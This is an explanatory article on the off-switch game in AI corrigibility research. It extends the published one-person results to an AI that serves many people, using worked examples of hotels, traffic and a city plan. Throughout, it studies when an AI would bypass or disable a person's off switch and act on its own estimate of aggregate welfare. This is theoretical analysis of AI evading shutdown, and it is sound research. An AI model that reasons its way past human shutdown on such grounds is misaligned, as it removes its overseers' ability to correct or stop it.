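# Why an AI that serves many people may stop deferring to any one of them: the off-switch game with pooled preferences

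## Why would an AI let a person switch it off?

The off-switch game is a game-theoretic model of an AI system that a person can turn off. The AI tries to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, shut itself down, or propose its action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Under certain assumptions, waiting is the AI's best option. The model belongs to research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Its published theorems concern one AI and one person. Many AI systems serve large numbers of people who disagree, and the one-person result does not apply to them unchanged.

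Researchers usually model a rational agent as having a fixed objective and choosing whichever action best achieves it in expectation. Such an agent achieves nothing once it is switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most objectives therefore give an agent a reason to stay running, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways to address this problem: designing the objective so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, keeping the agent from learning that shutdown is possible, making it prefer shutdown, and leaving it uncertain about its own objective. The off-switch game models the last approach.

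### Assistance games

Uncertainty about an objective is useful only if someone else knows the objective better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward in every outcome. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which represents what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, and the human knows that distribution too. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot and the robot benefits from learning, although the rules of the game set neither as a goal.

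Later writers call this an assistance game. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reduce the idea to three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of this framework, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, apply the framework to a robot that builds block structures with a person. The person an AI serves is called its principal.

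### The three moves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; published in conference proceedings in 2017) reduces the assistance game, which the same team had introduced earlier, to a single decision. A robot is considering an action *a*, which has utility U for the principal, with shutdown counted as zero. The principal is better off with the action if U is positive and with shutdown if U is negative. She knows whether U is positive or negative but cannot write her utility function down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. Each cell of the table gives the payoff, which is the same for both players.

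| The robot's move | The principal presses the switch | The principal does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Propose *a* and wait | 0 | U |
| Do *a* at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Doing *a* at once covers every way of bypassing the principal, including disabling the switch. The middle row has the same entry twice because, by the time she reaches for the switch, pressing it makes no difference.

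Write π(U) for the probability that the principal lets the action proceed when its utility is U. Proposing and waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U], where E is the average over the robot's belief. If the robot does not wait, it does best by taking the better of acting, worth E[U], and shutting down, worth nothing. The difference is the robot's incentive to defer:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive, the robot proposes its action and waits. When Δ is negative, it acts at once if E[U] is above zero and shuts itself down if E[U] is below zero. Wängberg and colleagues point out that the game fits any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human, so it doesn't require a literal switch.

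### A hotel booking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out a simple example of Russell's with numbers. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, could book her an expensive hotel but does not know how she would feel about it. He believes her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60.

Booking at once is worth the midpoint, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking and Alice approves exactly when she would like the hotel, she has a 60% chance of approving, and the average utility in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and the result is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

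All of the extra 8 comes from bookings that Alice stops. The hotels she would dislike turn up 40% of the time and have an average utility of −20, so stopping those bookings adds 0.4 × 20 = 8. Her approvals add nothing, since Rob would have booked in those cases anyway.

Now suppose Rob is much more confident, and his belief is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If he asks, there is a 90% chance of approval with an average utility of 45, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is still half a unit more than booking at once.

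Both ranges are 100 wide. If the part below zero has length L, the chance of a bad booking is L/100 and the average loss from one is L/2, so asking gains L²/200 over booking at once. Cutting L from 40 to 10 therefore cuts the gain to a sixteenth, from 8 to 0.5. Rob still gains something by asking as long as any of the range lies below zero, but he gains very little when he is confident.

### Theorem 1 and the value of information

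Alice in this example is a rational principal in the sense that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. She lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Their Theorem 1 concerns a principal of this kind, and it has two parts. The first is that Δ is never negative, so deferring is never worse than the best alternative. The second is that Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. With a rational principal the incentive takes the form

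Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) }

The left-hand quantity is what the robot gains by deferring instead of shutting down, which comes from the good actions the principal allows. The right-hand quantity is what it gains by deferring instead of acting at once, which comes from the bad actions she stops. In the first hotel case these are 18 and 8, and Δ is 8, the smaller of the two, because the robot compares deferring with its best alternative. Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive if U could be either positive or negative. The theorem holds for a belief of any shape and any confidence short of certainty.

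Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a standard result about the value of information. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility should never prefer to decide before seeing free evidence, provided the agent is certain to update on it by conditional probability. The agent can always see the evidence and then do what it would have done without it, so the evidence cannot lower the expected result, and it raises the expected result if some possible finding would change the decision. Alice's answer is evidence of this kind. It gives Rob the sign of U, which is all he needs to decide whether to book.

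The argument works only if the switch carries that information. Suppose a random power cut interrupted Rob's proposals 40% of the time, however Alice felt about the hotel. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the first hotel case, less than the 10 from booking at once. The chance of interruption is still 40%, but the value of deferring falls from 18 to 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the human's choice is independent of U, waiting is worth some fraction of E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and zero. A robot that modelled its principal as part of the environment, like lightning, would therefore have no positive reason to leave the switch alone.

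U also depends on facts, not just on the person's preferences. A robot that knows its principal's utility function perfectly might still lack a fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows to be disastrous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as a reason to want an off switch even on a robot with the right objective.

### Certainty, and people who make mistakes

If the robot is certain of U, the principal's decision gives it no new information about U. When U is positive, acting at once yields U, and waiting yields π(U)·U, which is smaller unless the principal is sure to approve. When U is negative, shutting down yields 0, and waiting yields less than 0 unless she is sure to press the off switch. So for a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the principal is rational (Corollary 1).

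Even then, deferring only ties with the best alternative, because Δ is exactly zero. A small penalty for deferring breaks the tie. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a version in which communication lowers the payoff and deferring requires one more message than acting. They find that a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. When the robot kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility, with no measure of how wrong it might be, deferring was never its best option.

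Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why human mistakes matter with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is very clear what the car should do, and the child has no idea when stopping would be wise, so giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The problem is the child's limited reasoning, so an adult with a physical disability would be a different case.

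To put numbers on this they model a principal who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she lets the action proceed is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β close to 0 she is rational. With a very large β she might as well toss a coin. They also take the robot's belief about U to be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to defer as

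Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here μ is the mean of the robot's belief about U, and |μ| is its absolute value. The variance of that belief is σ², so σ measures the robot's uncertainty. The slope of π is π′, meaning how much more likely the principal is to let the action proceed for each extra unit of utility, and E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief. C is the event that the principal corrects the robot by overruling its best guess, either by pressing the switch when μ is positive or by letting the action proceed when μ is negative. Pr(C) is the probability of C.

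The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution. For any smooth function f, the average of U·f(U) equals μ·E[f] + σ²·E[f′]. When μ is positive, Δ is the average of −U·(1 − π(U)), because deferring differs from acting only when the principal presses the switch. Applying the property gives −μ·E[1 − π] + σ²·E[π′], where E[1 − π] is the probability that she presses it. The same argument works when μ is negative.

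The subtracted term, |μ|·Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random, and the σ² term is what it expects to gain because they depend on U. If a principal's choices follow U closely, π is steep around zero, which makes the average slope E[π′] larger. The variance σ² multiplies this slope.

Suppose an action has μ = 10 and the passenger has β = 10, so she would press the switch about 27% of the time on an action worth 10 to her. If the car is nearly certain, with σ = 1, the informative part of the formula (the gain) is about 0.02 and the loss is about 2.7. Δ is then about −2.7, and the car should drive on without offering the switch. If only the car's uncertainty changes, to σ = 30, the gain is about 9.9 and the loss about 3.9, so Δ is about +6 and the car should offer her the switch. With the same uncertainty, a fully rational passenger would raise Δ to 7.6.

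Making an AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants can make it more deferential but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy reading of the principal's preference. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Inflating σ beyond that point raised Δ but lowered the value, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose among. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. An AI designed this way will still have a small σ if it has a lot of good evidence.

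### Deferring and listening

Rob can either defer to Alice or listen to her. Deferring means leaving the decision to whoever holds the switch and being bound by it. Listening means treating a press of the switch as evidence and then deciding for oneself. If Alice is rational, the difference has no practical effect, because a press shows that U is negative and Rob would stop even if free to ignore it.

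Neth shows that deferring and listening can differ in value when a principal's answers can mislead. Suppose the confident Rob, whose belief about the hotel's utility runs from −10 to 90, faces a 2% chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Deferring is now worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Listening is still worth exactly 40, because Rob will book whatever she says. Refusals are rare, and enough of them are errors that the hotel has an expected utility of about 2.8 even after a refusal.

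Good's theorem is about learning from evidence, and it assumes that the agent keeps all its options after seeing that evidence. A robot that defers gives up the option to keep acting after a person presses the off switch. The theorem therefore supports the off-switch result only when a press would also convince the robot that switching off is best. Neth also questions whether real AI agents would value information as the theorem requires, but the distinction between learning from a person and deferring to them doesn't depend on that doubt.

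How well an AI's listening protects a person depends on how it interprets her actions. In the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person wants one of two shapes, and the robot has to infer which from where she places her blocks. A conventional robot interprets each placement as if she were building alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, then in some positions no placement available to her will stop it from completing that shape. This happens even though the robot takes her placements into account, because her best move towards the shape she wants is also a sensible move towards the other one. They fix this by having the robot treat her placements as deliberate signals, which lets her steer it whatever it believed at the start. If she had a switch that the robot had to obey, she could stop the build without first changing the robot's belief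 about which shape she wants.

### What the result takes for granted

In the off-switch game, a press of the switch is the robot's only source of information about U once play begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They warn that if the robot could learn about the objective in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide whether to act or shut down. When the robot defers, it gives up the final decision in exchange for the principal's knowledge, so it has less reason to defer if it can get the same knowledge elsewhere. The σ in Theorem 2 measures only what the robot has yet to learn.

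The game also gives the principal and the robot the same U. A rational principal presses the off switch when U is negative, and the robot is trying to maximise U, so any action she refuses is also bad by the robot's own objective. The proof of Theorem 1 depends on this when it replaces π(U) with a test of whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players could, at the extreme, represent all of humanity and all AI systems. But a single player has a single utility function, and they leave adding a second human to future work.

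*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) defines a multi-principal assistance game as one in which a single AI acts for several principals. Their payoffs may differ widely, and the AI does not know them at the start. The AI maximises a combination of those payoffs, such as their sum, while each principal pursues her own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

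## Why does one person's refusal stop being decisive when the AI serves many?

Suppose an AI manages traffic for a neighbourhood of 100 households and could move through-traffic from one street to another. Sixty households would get a quieter street and gain 3 units of utility each. The other 40 would get the cars and lose 2 each. A unit means the same in every household, and shutdown again counts as zero. The AI's objective is total utility, so moving the traffic is worth 60 × 3 − 40 × 2 = +100, an average of +1 per household.

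The AI knows all of this. It proposes the change and gives the off switch to a woman in one of the 40 households. She is right to press it, because she gets 0 instead of −2. By the AI's measure her press is a mistake, because it spares 40 households a loss of 2 each but deprives the other 60 of a gain of 3 each, so the total falls from +100 to 0. The same would be true if someone in any of the other 39 households held the switch.

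If the AI served only her, the change would be worth −2 under its objective, so the AI would leave the traffic where it was whether or not she had a switch. It would know as much about her as it does when it serves many people, and only its objective would differ.

The AI's confidence also matters, but confidence alone would not make deferring worse than acting. With one rational principal, certainty only reduces Δ, the incentive to defer, to zero. Suppose a randomly chosen household in the neighbourhood gets the switch. It has a 60% chance of approving, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per household. Acting at once is worth 1, so Δ is −0.4. If every household had a switch and a single press stopped the change, deferring would be worth nothing and Δ would be −1.

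One reason Neth gives for an AI not deferring is that it may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. When one of the 40 people presses the off switch, she reveals her actual preference without error. Her press is a poor guide only to the total of all 40 people's preferences.

Fickinger and colleagues let the AI's objective be any social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's utilities into a single number. Their two examples are the sum of the utilities and the lowest utility anyone receives. An AI that maximizes the lowest utility makes the worst-off person as well off as it can. In the neighbourhood example, the lowest utility is −2, so this AI would leave the traffic alone.

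If every household has a switch, a refusal from any one of them is decisive again. The change goes ahead only if no household loses by it, meaning that the lowest utility is zero or more. This is the single-person game with U equal to the lowest utility, so Theorem 1 applies in full. One household that would lose 0.01 could stop a change that would bring the other 99 a gain of 3 each. An AI that adds utilities would go ahead with that change, and whether it ought to is a separate moral question.

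### Russell's loyal robot and impartial robot

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) argues for building machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and devotes much of a chapter to whom an AI should serve. Russell starts with a robot, Robbie, that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her wedding anniversary dinner, which clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane.

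If Harriet cares about other people, she would not want Robbie to harm them for her benefit, and a loyal Robbie would not do it. If she doesn't care, nothing in Robbie's objective stops him from delaying planes or stealing from online bank accounts for her. Russell doubts that laws would contain Robbie. He thinks making Harriet liable for the damage would simply ensure that Robbie acts undetectably. Robbie could also do a lot of harm legally, by cutting in line at the checkout or by walking past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream is melting. Russell concludes that it is hard to make a loyal AI work unless it also considers other people's preferences.

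Loyal Robbie is the robot in the single-person off-switch game. Harriet, his principal, can switch him off, and he has good reason to let her. The single-person theorem protects only her. The passengers on the delayed plane would have no such influence even if they had a switch, because Robbie's objective does not include their utilities.

Russell then considers a robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight and maximises the sum. Harriet comes home after a long day without lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to make her own dinner, and leaves. Russell calls this the Somalia problem and treats it as an obstacle to such robots ever existing, because nobody would buy one. The owner's wishes have also stopped being decisive here, since Harriet would press a switch to keep Robbie at home, and by his objective she would be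 wrong to press it.

His tentative answer is to give Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him, or to have society compensate her for its claim on Robbie's time. In a review titled *Russell’s Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. Hanson also thinks the problem would be smaller if most people had such robots, because the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them.

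In the neighbourhood example, an owner's refusal would be decisive only if the AI gave her more than 51 times the weight of anyone else. Suppose the AI counts one of the 40 objectors W times and everyone else once. The other 99 households together gain 102 and she loses 2, so the objective is 102 − 2W, which is negative only if W is more than 51. Such an AI would also impose a loss of up to 51 units on her neighbours to give her a gain of one. In a city of 100,000 households with the same proportions of winners and losers, W would have to exceed 50,001. A little extra weight might be enough to get Harriet her dinner, but it wouldn't give her a veto over an action that affects a city.

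*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists the off-switch result for a single human among the basic results of the field, and decisions that affect more than one person among the open research problems.

### The general case

The many-person calculation below is this reference's own and builds on the published single-person results. Non-exhaustive searches found no existing theorem about the off-switch game with many principals. The closest published extensions change other parts of the game. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study several AI agents that answer to one human, and *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also extends the game to more than one agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has one AI and one human, and the AI may have information the human lacks. In optimal play, that AI sometimes avoids shutdown even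 when the human is perfectly rational. In the neighbourhood, this can happen even when nobody lacks information.

Write person i's utility from the action as

Uᵢ = M + Dᵢ

where M is the aggregate, meaning the average utility across everyone, and Dᵢ is the amount by which person i differs from that average. Across the population the differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the spread. The AI does not know M exactly. Its belief about M is also normal, with a mean m above zero and a standard deviation τ, which is its remaining uncertainty. The differences are independent of M, and the population is large enough for one person's own share of the average to be negligible. Maximising the average and maximising the sum come to the same thing when the number of people is fixed.

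The AI can act at once, which it expects to be worth m, or it can give the off switch to someone whose preferences it has not observed and abide by her decision. She presses the switch if her own utility from the action is below zero and otherwise lets the action proceed.

The AI is ignorant about her utility in two ways, since it doesn't know M and it doesn't know how she differs from M. Independent variances add, so its belief about her utility is normal with mean m and variance

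v² = τ² + s²

She therefore presses with probability Φ(−m/v), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Deferring gives a different result from acting immediately only when she presses the off switch, which replaces M with 0. So Δ is the probability that she presses, multiplied by minus the average of M when she does. For Δ to be positive, her press must be strong enough evidence against the action to bring the aggregate's expected value below zero.

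How much her refusal lowers the AI's estimate of M depends on how closely her utility tracks everyone's. If the AI learned that her utility was exactly u, it would revise its estimate from m to m + (τ²/v²)(u − m). The fraction τ²/v² is the share of the AI's uncertainty about her utility that comes from uncertainty about the aggregate. The rest comes from how she differs from other people. If τ is much smaller than s, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate hardly moves, even if she strongly dislikes the action.

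It remains to average this revised estimate over the values of u that make her press. A property of the normal distribution is that u − m, averaged over the cases with u below zero and multiplied by their probability, equals −v·φ(m/v), where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. Putting this in gives

Δ = (τ²/v)·φ(m/v) − m·Φ(−m/v)

The subtracted term is m, the value of acting, times the probability of a press. This is the value the AI would expect to lose if presses were independent of M. The other term is the value of what a press reveals about M. It is multiplied by τ², so it disappears when the AI has nothing left to learn about the aggregate.

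This has exactly the same form as the result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved for one person who makes mistakes (Theorem 2). For a given M, a randomly chosen person lets the action proceed with probability Φ(M/s), which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as M increases. Similarly, an error-prone principal becomes more likely to approve an action as it gets better for her. Substituting Φ(M/s) for π(U) in Theorem 2 gives the many-person formula, with the spread s replacing β, the measure of how error-prone the principal is.

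To an AI that maximises the total, a crowd of perfectly rational people who disagree is mathematically the same as one person who often makes mistakes. An objector on the noisy street knows what is good for her, unlike the toddler in the self-driving car, but the AI discounts her press as it would the toddler's.

The correspondence also gives an exact threshold if the personal differences follow a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The share of people who would let the action proceed is then 1/(1 + e^(−M/β)). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same formula for human error, but here β is the scale of people's disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an AI with a normal belief, facing one person who errs according to this formula, prefers to bypass her whenever |μ| is greater than σ²/2β. Their theorem concerns a single human with a single utility,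 but the algebra carries over. An AI serving many rational people whose differences are logistic should therefore act at once whenever m is greater than τ²/2β, a threshold that falls to a quarter when τ is halved.

Their paper is mainly about several AI agents facing one human. If the utility of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate utilities, agents that would defer on their own also defer as a group. If the actions combine in other ways, the group may not defer. The many-person game differs in adding utilities across people, which can lead the AI to stop deferring to any one of them.

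### What happens as the AI becomes certain

Suppose first that everyone is affected alike, so s is zero and v equals τ. The formula becomes

Δ = τ·φ(m/τ) − m·Φ(−m/τ)

which is the average loss from the cases in which the action is bad for everybody, multiplied by their probability. It is positive for any τ above zero. This is Theorem 1 again, with a normal belief. A thousand people who agree completely can be replaced by one of them, and her refusal is as informative as a principal's refusal in the original game.

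Now let people differ, and let τ shrink to zero while s stays where it is. The informative term vanishes, v tends to s, and Δ tends to

−m·Φ(−m/s)

Φ(−m/s) is the proportion of the population who are objectors, people for whom the action is worse than shutdown. So an AI that is certain of the aggregate expects to lose the action's average benefit times this proportion. In the neighbourhood example, the expected loss is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, as before.

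A spread of 4 around a mean of 1 also produces 40% objectors in the normal model. The table shows how Δ changes as the AI's remaining uncertainty falls, both for this population and for one in which everyone agrees.

| Remaining uncertainty (τ) | Δ if everyone agrees (s = 0) | Δ if people differ (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.76 | +0.28 |
| 2 | +0.40 | −0.06 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.38 |
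| 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

With τ at 3 the AI does well to ask a stranger, even though there is a 42% chance that she will press and even though her reasons may be entirely her own. Her press would lower its estimate of the aggregate from 1 to about −0.7. With τ at 1 her press would lower the estimate only to about 0.8, and the AI would regret being bound by it. The incentive changes sign when τ is about 2.2. (For logistic differences with the same spread, the threshold from the theorem of Agrawal and colleagues puts the change at 2.1, so the exact shape of the bell curve makes little difference here.)

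Both columns fall as the AI learns more. When everyone agrees, the AI's gain from deferring falls to zero but not below it, so a designer who wanted to keep the switch would only have to break the tie between deferring and not deferring. When people differ, an AI that is certain loses 0.4 units per household each time it defers, and a designer would have to outweigh that loss, which totals 40,000 units for a city of 100,000 households.

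Nobody in the right-hand column makes a mistake. Every person presses exactly when the action is bad for her, and at τ = 0 the AI's estimate of the aggregate is correct. Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, under which an AI that is certain loses nothing by deferring to a rational human, does not apply here. The corollary is about a human who presses when U, the quantity the AI is maximising, is negative. Each person in the neighbourhood presses when her own Uᵢ is negative, but the AI is maximising M.

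According to Remark 1 of the same paper, an AI's incentive to defer to someone comes from uncertainty about that person's preferences and the assumption that the person is good at acting on them. Both conditions hold for a household picked at random. The AI does not know whether the people in it will gain or lose, and they choose correctly either way. Yet Δ is −0.4. The remark also depends on the person's preferences being the AI's objective, which is true by construction when there is only one person.

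If people differ enormously compared with both m and τ, Δ tends to −m/2, because one person's answer then predicts the aggregate no better than a coin toss. If m is close to zero, the AI has no strong view of its own and Δ is positive for any τ above zero, so even one person's opinion is worth having.

People who support an action can lose influence too. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for a principal who errs equally in both directions, an AI is as willing to defer about an action it expects to be worth −m as about one it expects to be worth +m. The same symmetry holds for a population whose differences are normally distributed. If the AI were certain that the traffic plan had an average value of −1, it would do better to shut down than to let a random household decide, because that household might be one of the minority who gain from the plan and would approve it.

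### Disagreement is not uncertainty

The AI's uncertainty about people's average preference, τ, can be small even when the spread of their preferences, s, is large. Disagreement among the people it serves therefore doesn't by itself make the AI unsure what to do or give it much reason to defer.

Suppose an AI serves only Alice and believes that an action has a 60% chance of gaining her 3 and a 40% chance of losing her 2. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and acting at once is worth 1, so Δ is +0.8. If the AI instead serves all 100 households in the neighbourhood and gives the switch to one at random, the person holding it faces the same odds and stakes, but Δ is −0.4. Alice's answer settles whether the action is good by the AI's objective, whereas the AI learns from the random household's answer only which street that household is on, and it already knew that 40 of the households were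 on the noisy one.

One household's refusal can still be useful if the AI is uncertain about the aggregate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the cars would disturb 40 households, which makes the total +100, and a 40% chance that they would disturb 80, which makes the total 20 × 3 − 80 × 2 = −100. Acting at once is then worth +20 on average. A random household would approve 60% of the time if the total were +100 but only 20% of the time if it were −100, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 28. Δ is therefore 28 − 20 = +8 for the neighbourhood as a whole. Deferring helps because a household is twice as likely to refuse when the plan is bad.

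Even when people have the same tastes and values, s can be large. Russell points out that people with identical preferences still face trade-offs, since everyone might want to be the all-powerful ruler of the universe and most would be disappointed. All 100 households like quiet, but they disagree about the plan because it gives quiet to some at the expense of the rest.

Households would disagree less if they cared about one another. Russell discusses a simple model of altruism in which Alice's overall utility is her own well-being plus some multiple of Bob's. In the neighbourhood, each household could similarly give weight c to the average well-being and 1 − c to its own. The average stays at +1, but a household on the noisy street now has a utility of −2(1 − c) + c, which is no longer negative once c reaches two-thirds. Nobody would then press the off switch, and refusals would agree with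 the total. In the normal model, this altruism reduces the spread from s to (1 − c)s. With c at one-half, the spread would fall from 4 to 2 and the proportion of objectors from 40% to 31%. An AI that was certain of the total would still have reason to bypass those objectors.

A common objection to Russell's approach is that there can be no single correct value system for a machine to learn. Russell replies that the machine only needs to predict what each person wants, much as a chef learns to cook different dishes for different customers. A robot can avoid cooking meat in a vegetarian household and still cook it for the neighbours. In principle, he writes, a machine could learn eight billion preference models, one for every person on Earth. This would be easier than it sounds because people have much in common and machines can share what they learn. That answers the objection, but in the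 off-switch game, Δ would be negative for a machine with all eight billion models, because its remaining uncertainty would be close to zero while the spread of preferences would be as wide as humanity's.

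## How quickly does pooled evidence remove the reason to defer?

The speed depends on how much people differ and on how far the AI's estimate of the aggregate is from zero. Suppose the AI that managed traffic for 100 households now works for a large city. It is considering a plan with an estimated average benefit of m = +1 per household, but the effects vary across households with a spread of s = 10. The AI knows the spread and started with a flat prior, meaning it treated every possible average as equally likely. It then learned exactly how much the plan would help or harm n households picked at random.

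The AI's estimate is the average over those n households. The standard deviation of its belief about the whole city is s/√n, so τ² = 100/n. The table, calculated with the formula for Δ, shows what the AI would gain or lose by giving the off switch to one new household. The estimate is 1 in every row, so only the amount of evidence changes.

| Households observed (n) | Remaining uncertainty (τ) | Chance that the plan is bad on average | Estimate of M after a new household presses | Δ |
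|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 46% | −4.96 | +2.34 |
| 4 | 5 | 42% | −0.91 | +0.42 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 39% | −0.01 | +0.006 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 38% | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 16% | +0.91 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | practically zero | +0.999 | −0.46 |

After observing eight households, the AI still gains very slightly by deferring. After nine, it does better by acting, even though it sees a 38% chance that the plan would make the city worse off. A tenth household's refusal would lower its estimate only from 1 to 0.09, and an AI that maximises the total goes ahead whenever its estimate is above zero.

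After 10,000 households, the estimate is ten standard deviations above zero, and about 46% of the city's households object to the plan. Most of the fall in Δ happens much earlier, with Δ already at −0.42 after 100 households.

The AI would stop deferring long before it had strong evidence by ordinary statistical standards. An estimate of +1 would differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level only after about 385 households, roughly 40 times as many as it takes to end deference.

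The same evidence would leave a personal assistant with a strong reason to defer. Suppose an assistant served only one new customer and used data from the 10,000 households to predict what she wanted. It would know the city's average almost perfectly but would still be unsure about her, because people differ by 10 units. Its Δ would be about +3.5. Data about other people can't remove that uncertainty, so the assistant would keep its strong reason to defer until it learned about her in particular.

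### A rule of thumb

At the point where deferring and acting are equally good, the two terms in the formula for Δ are equal. With τ² = s²/n, that condition becomes

√(n(n+1)) = (s/m) · φ(m/v) / Φ(−m/v)

When m is small compared with s, φ is close to 0.4 and Φ is close to one-half, so their ratio is close to 0.8. The left-hand side is about half a household more than n, but the ratio is also slightly above 0.8, and these two corrections nearly cancel. Deference to one new person therefore ends at about

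n = 0.8 · s/m

For the city, the rule gives 8 households, and the exact figure is 8.1. If the average benefit were 0.1, the AI would defer until it had observed about 80 households, and if the benefit were 0.01, about 800. The rule stays close to the exact figure even for fairly large benefits. When m is 5, the rule gives 1.6 and the exact figure is 1.7.

The number of households needed for a statistical test grows with the square of s/m, so as the average benefit shrinks, that number rises further above the number at which deference ends. At an average benefit of 0.1, the test would need more than 38,000 households, but deference would still end at about 80.

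The rule can also be written in terms of τ. The AI stops deferring when τ² falls below about 1.25 · m · s, however it came by its evidence. Suppose each reading of a household contained an independent error as large as the spread itself. Each household would then be worth half as much evidence, and deference would last until the sixteenth. If the AI instead started with knowledge worth five households, perhaps from a similar plan in another city, three more would be enough. (An error that affects every reading in the same direction does not average out in this way, and the rule does not allow for it.)

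Keeping the estimate at 1 makes the effect of evidence easy to see, but a real estimate would vary from sample to sample. If the true average is +1, the average of eight households has a standard error of 3.5, so it could easily be +4 or −3. In only about one sample in five would the estimate be close enough to zero for the AI to defer to a ninth household. In most of the others, the AI would act at once or, if the estimate was well below zero, shut itself down. Deference therefore usually ends sooner than the rule suggests.

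### People the AI has already counted

The table assumes that the household with the switch is new to the AI. Suppose instead that the AI has observed four households and gives the switch to one that would lose 6 units under the plan. The AI's average already includes that loss. The AI knows this household will press the switch, so it expects to lose the plan's full benefit, and Δ is −1. If a new household held the switch, Δ would be +0.42.

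If the AI gave the switch to an observed household that would gain from the plan, the household would certainly approve and Δ would be zero. The AI would learn nothing from the answer in either case, so it has least reason to defer to an objector whose loss it has measured exactly.

With 10,000 households, someone the AI has not observed can tell it almost as little about the aggregate as someone it has. The last row of the table is therefore very close to the limit for an AI that is certain.

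The households in the AI's sample are the kind of alternative source of information that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about.

### Listening keeps its value

Unlike deferring, listening can't have a negative value, because the AI remains free to ignore the answer. In the city, the value of listening to one press equals Δ while Δ is positive and is zero afterwards. With eight households observed, a press would bring the estimate just below zero, so the AI would stop whether or not it had to. With nine, the estimate would stay above zero, so the AI would continue.

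At that point, if the tenth household told the AI exactly how much it would gain or lose, the AI would still expect to gain about 0.10 by listening, because learning of a very large loss could change its decision. It would lose 0.04 by letting the same household decide. So an AI can have a good reason to consult people even when it no longer has a reason to obey them. This assumes that asking has no downside and that the answers are honest.

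### An objector who judges the common good

So far, every household has pressed the off switch in its own interest. Suppose instead that a resident presses it only when she believes the plan is bad for the city as a whole. She and the AI now have the same objective, as in the original game, so whether the AI should defer to her depends on what she knows.

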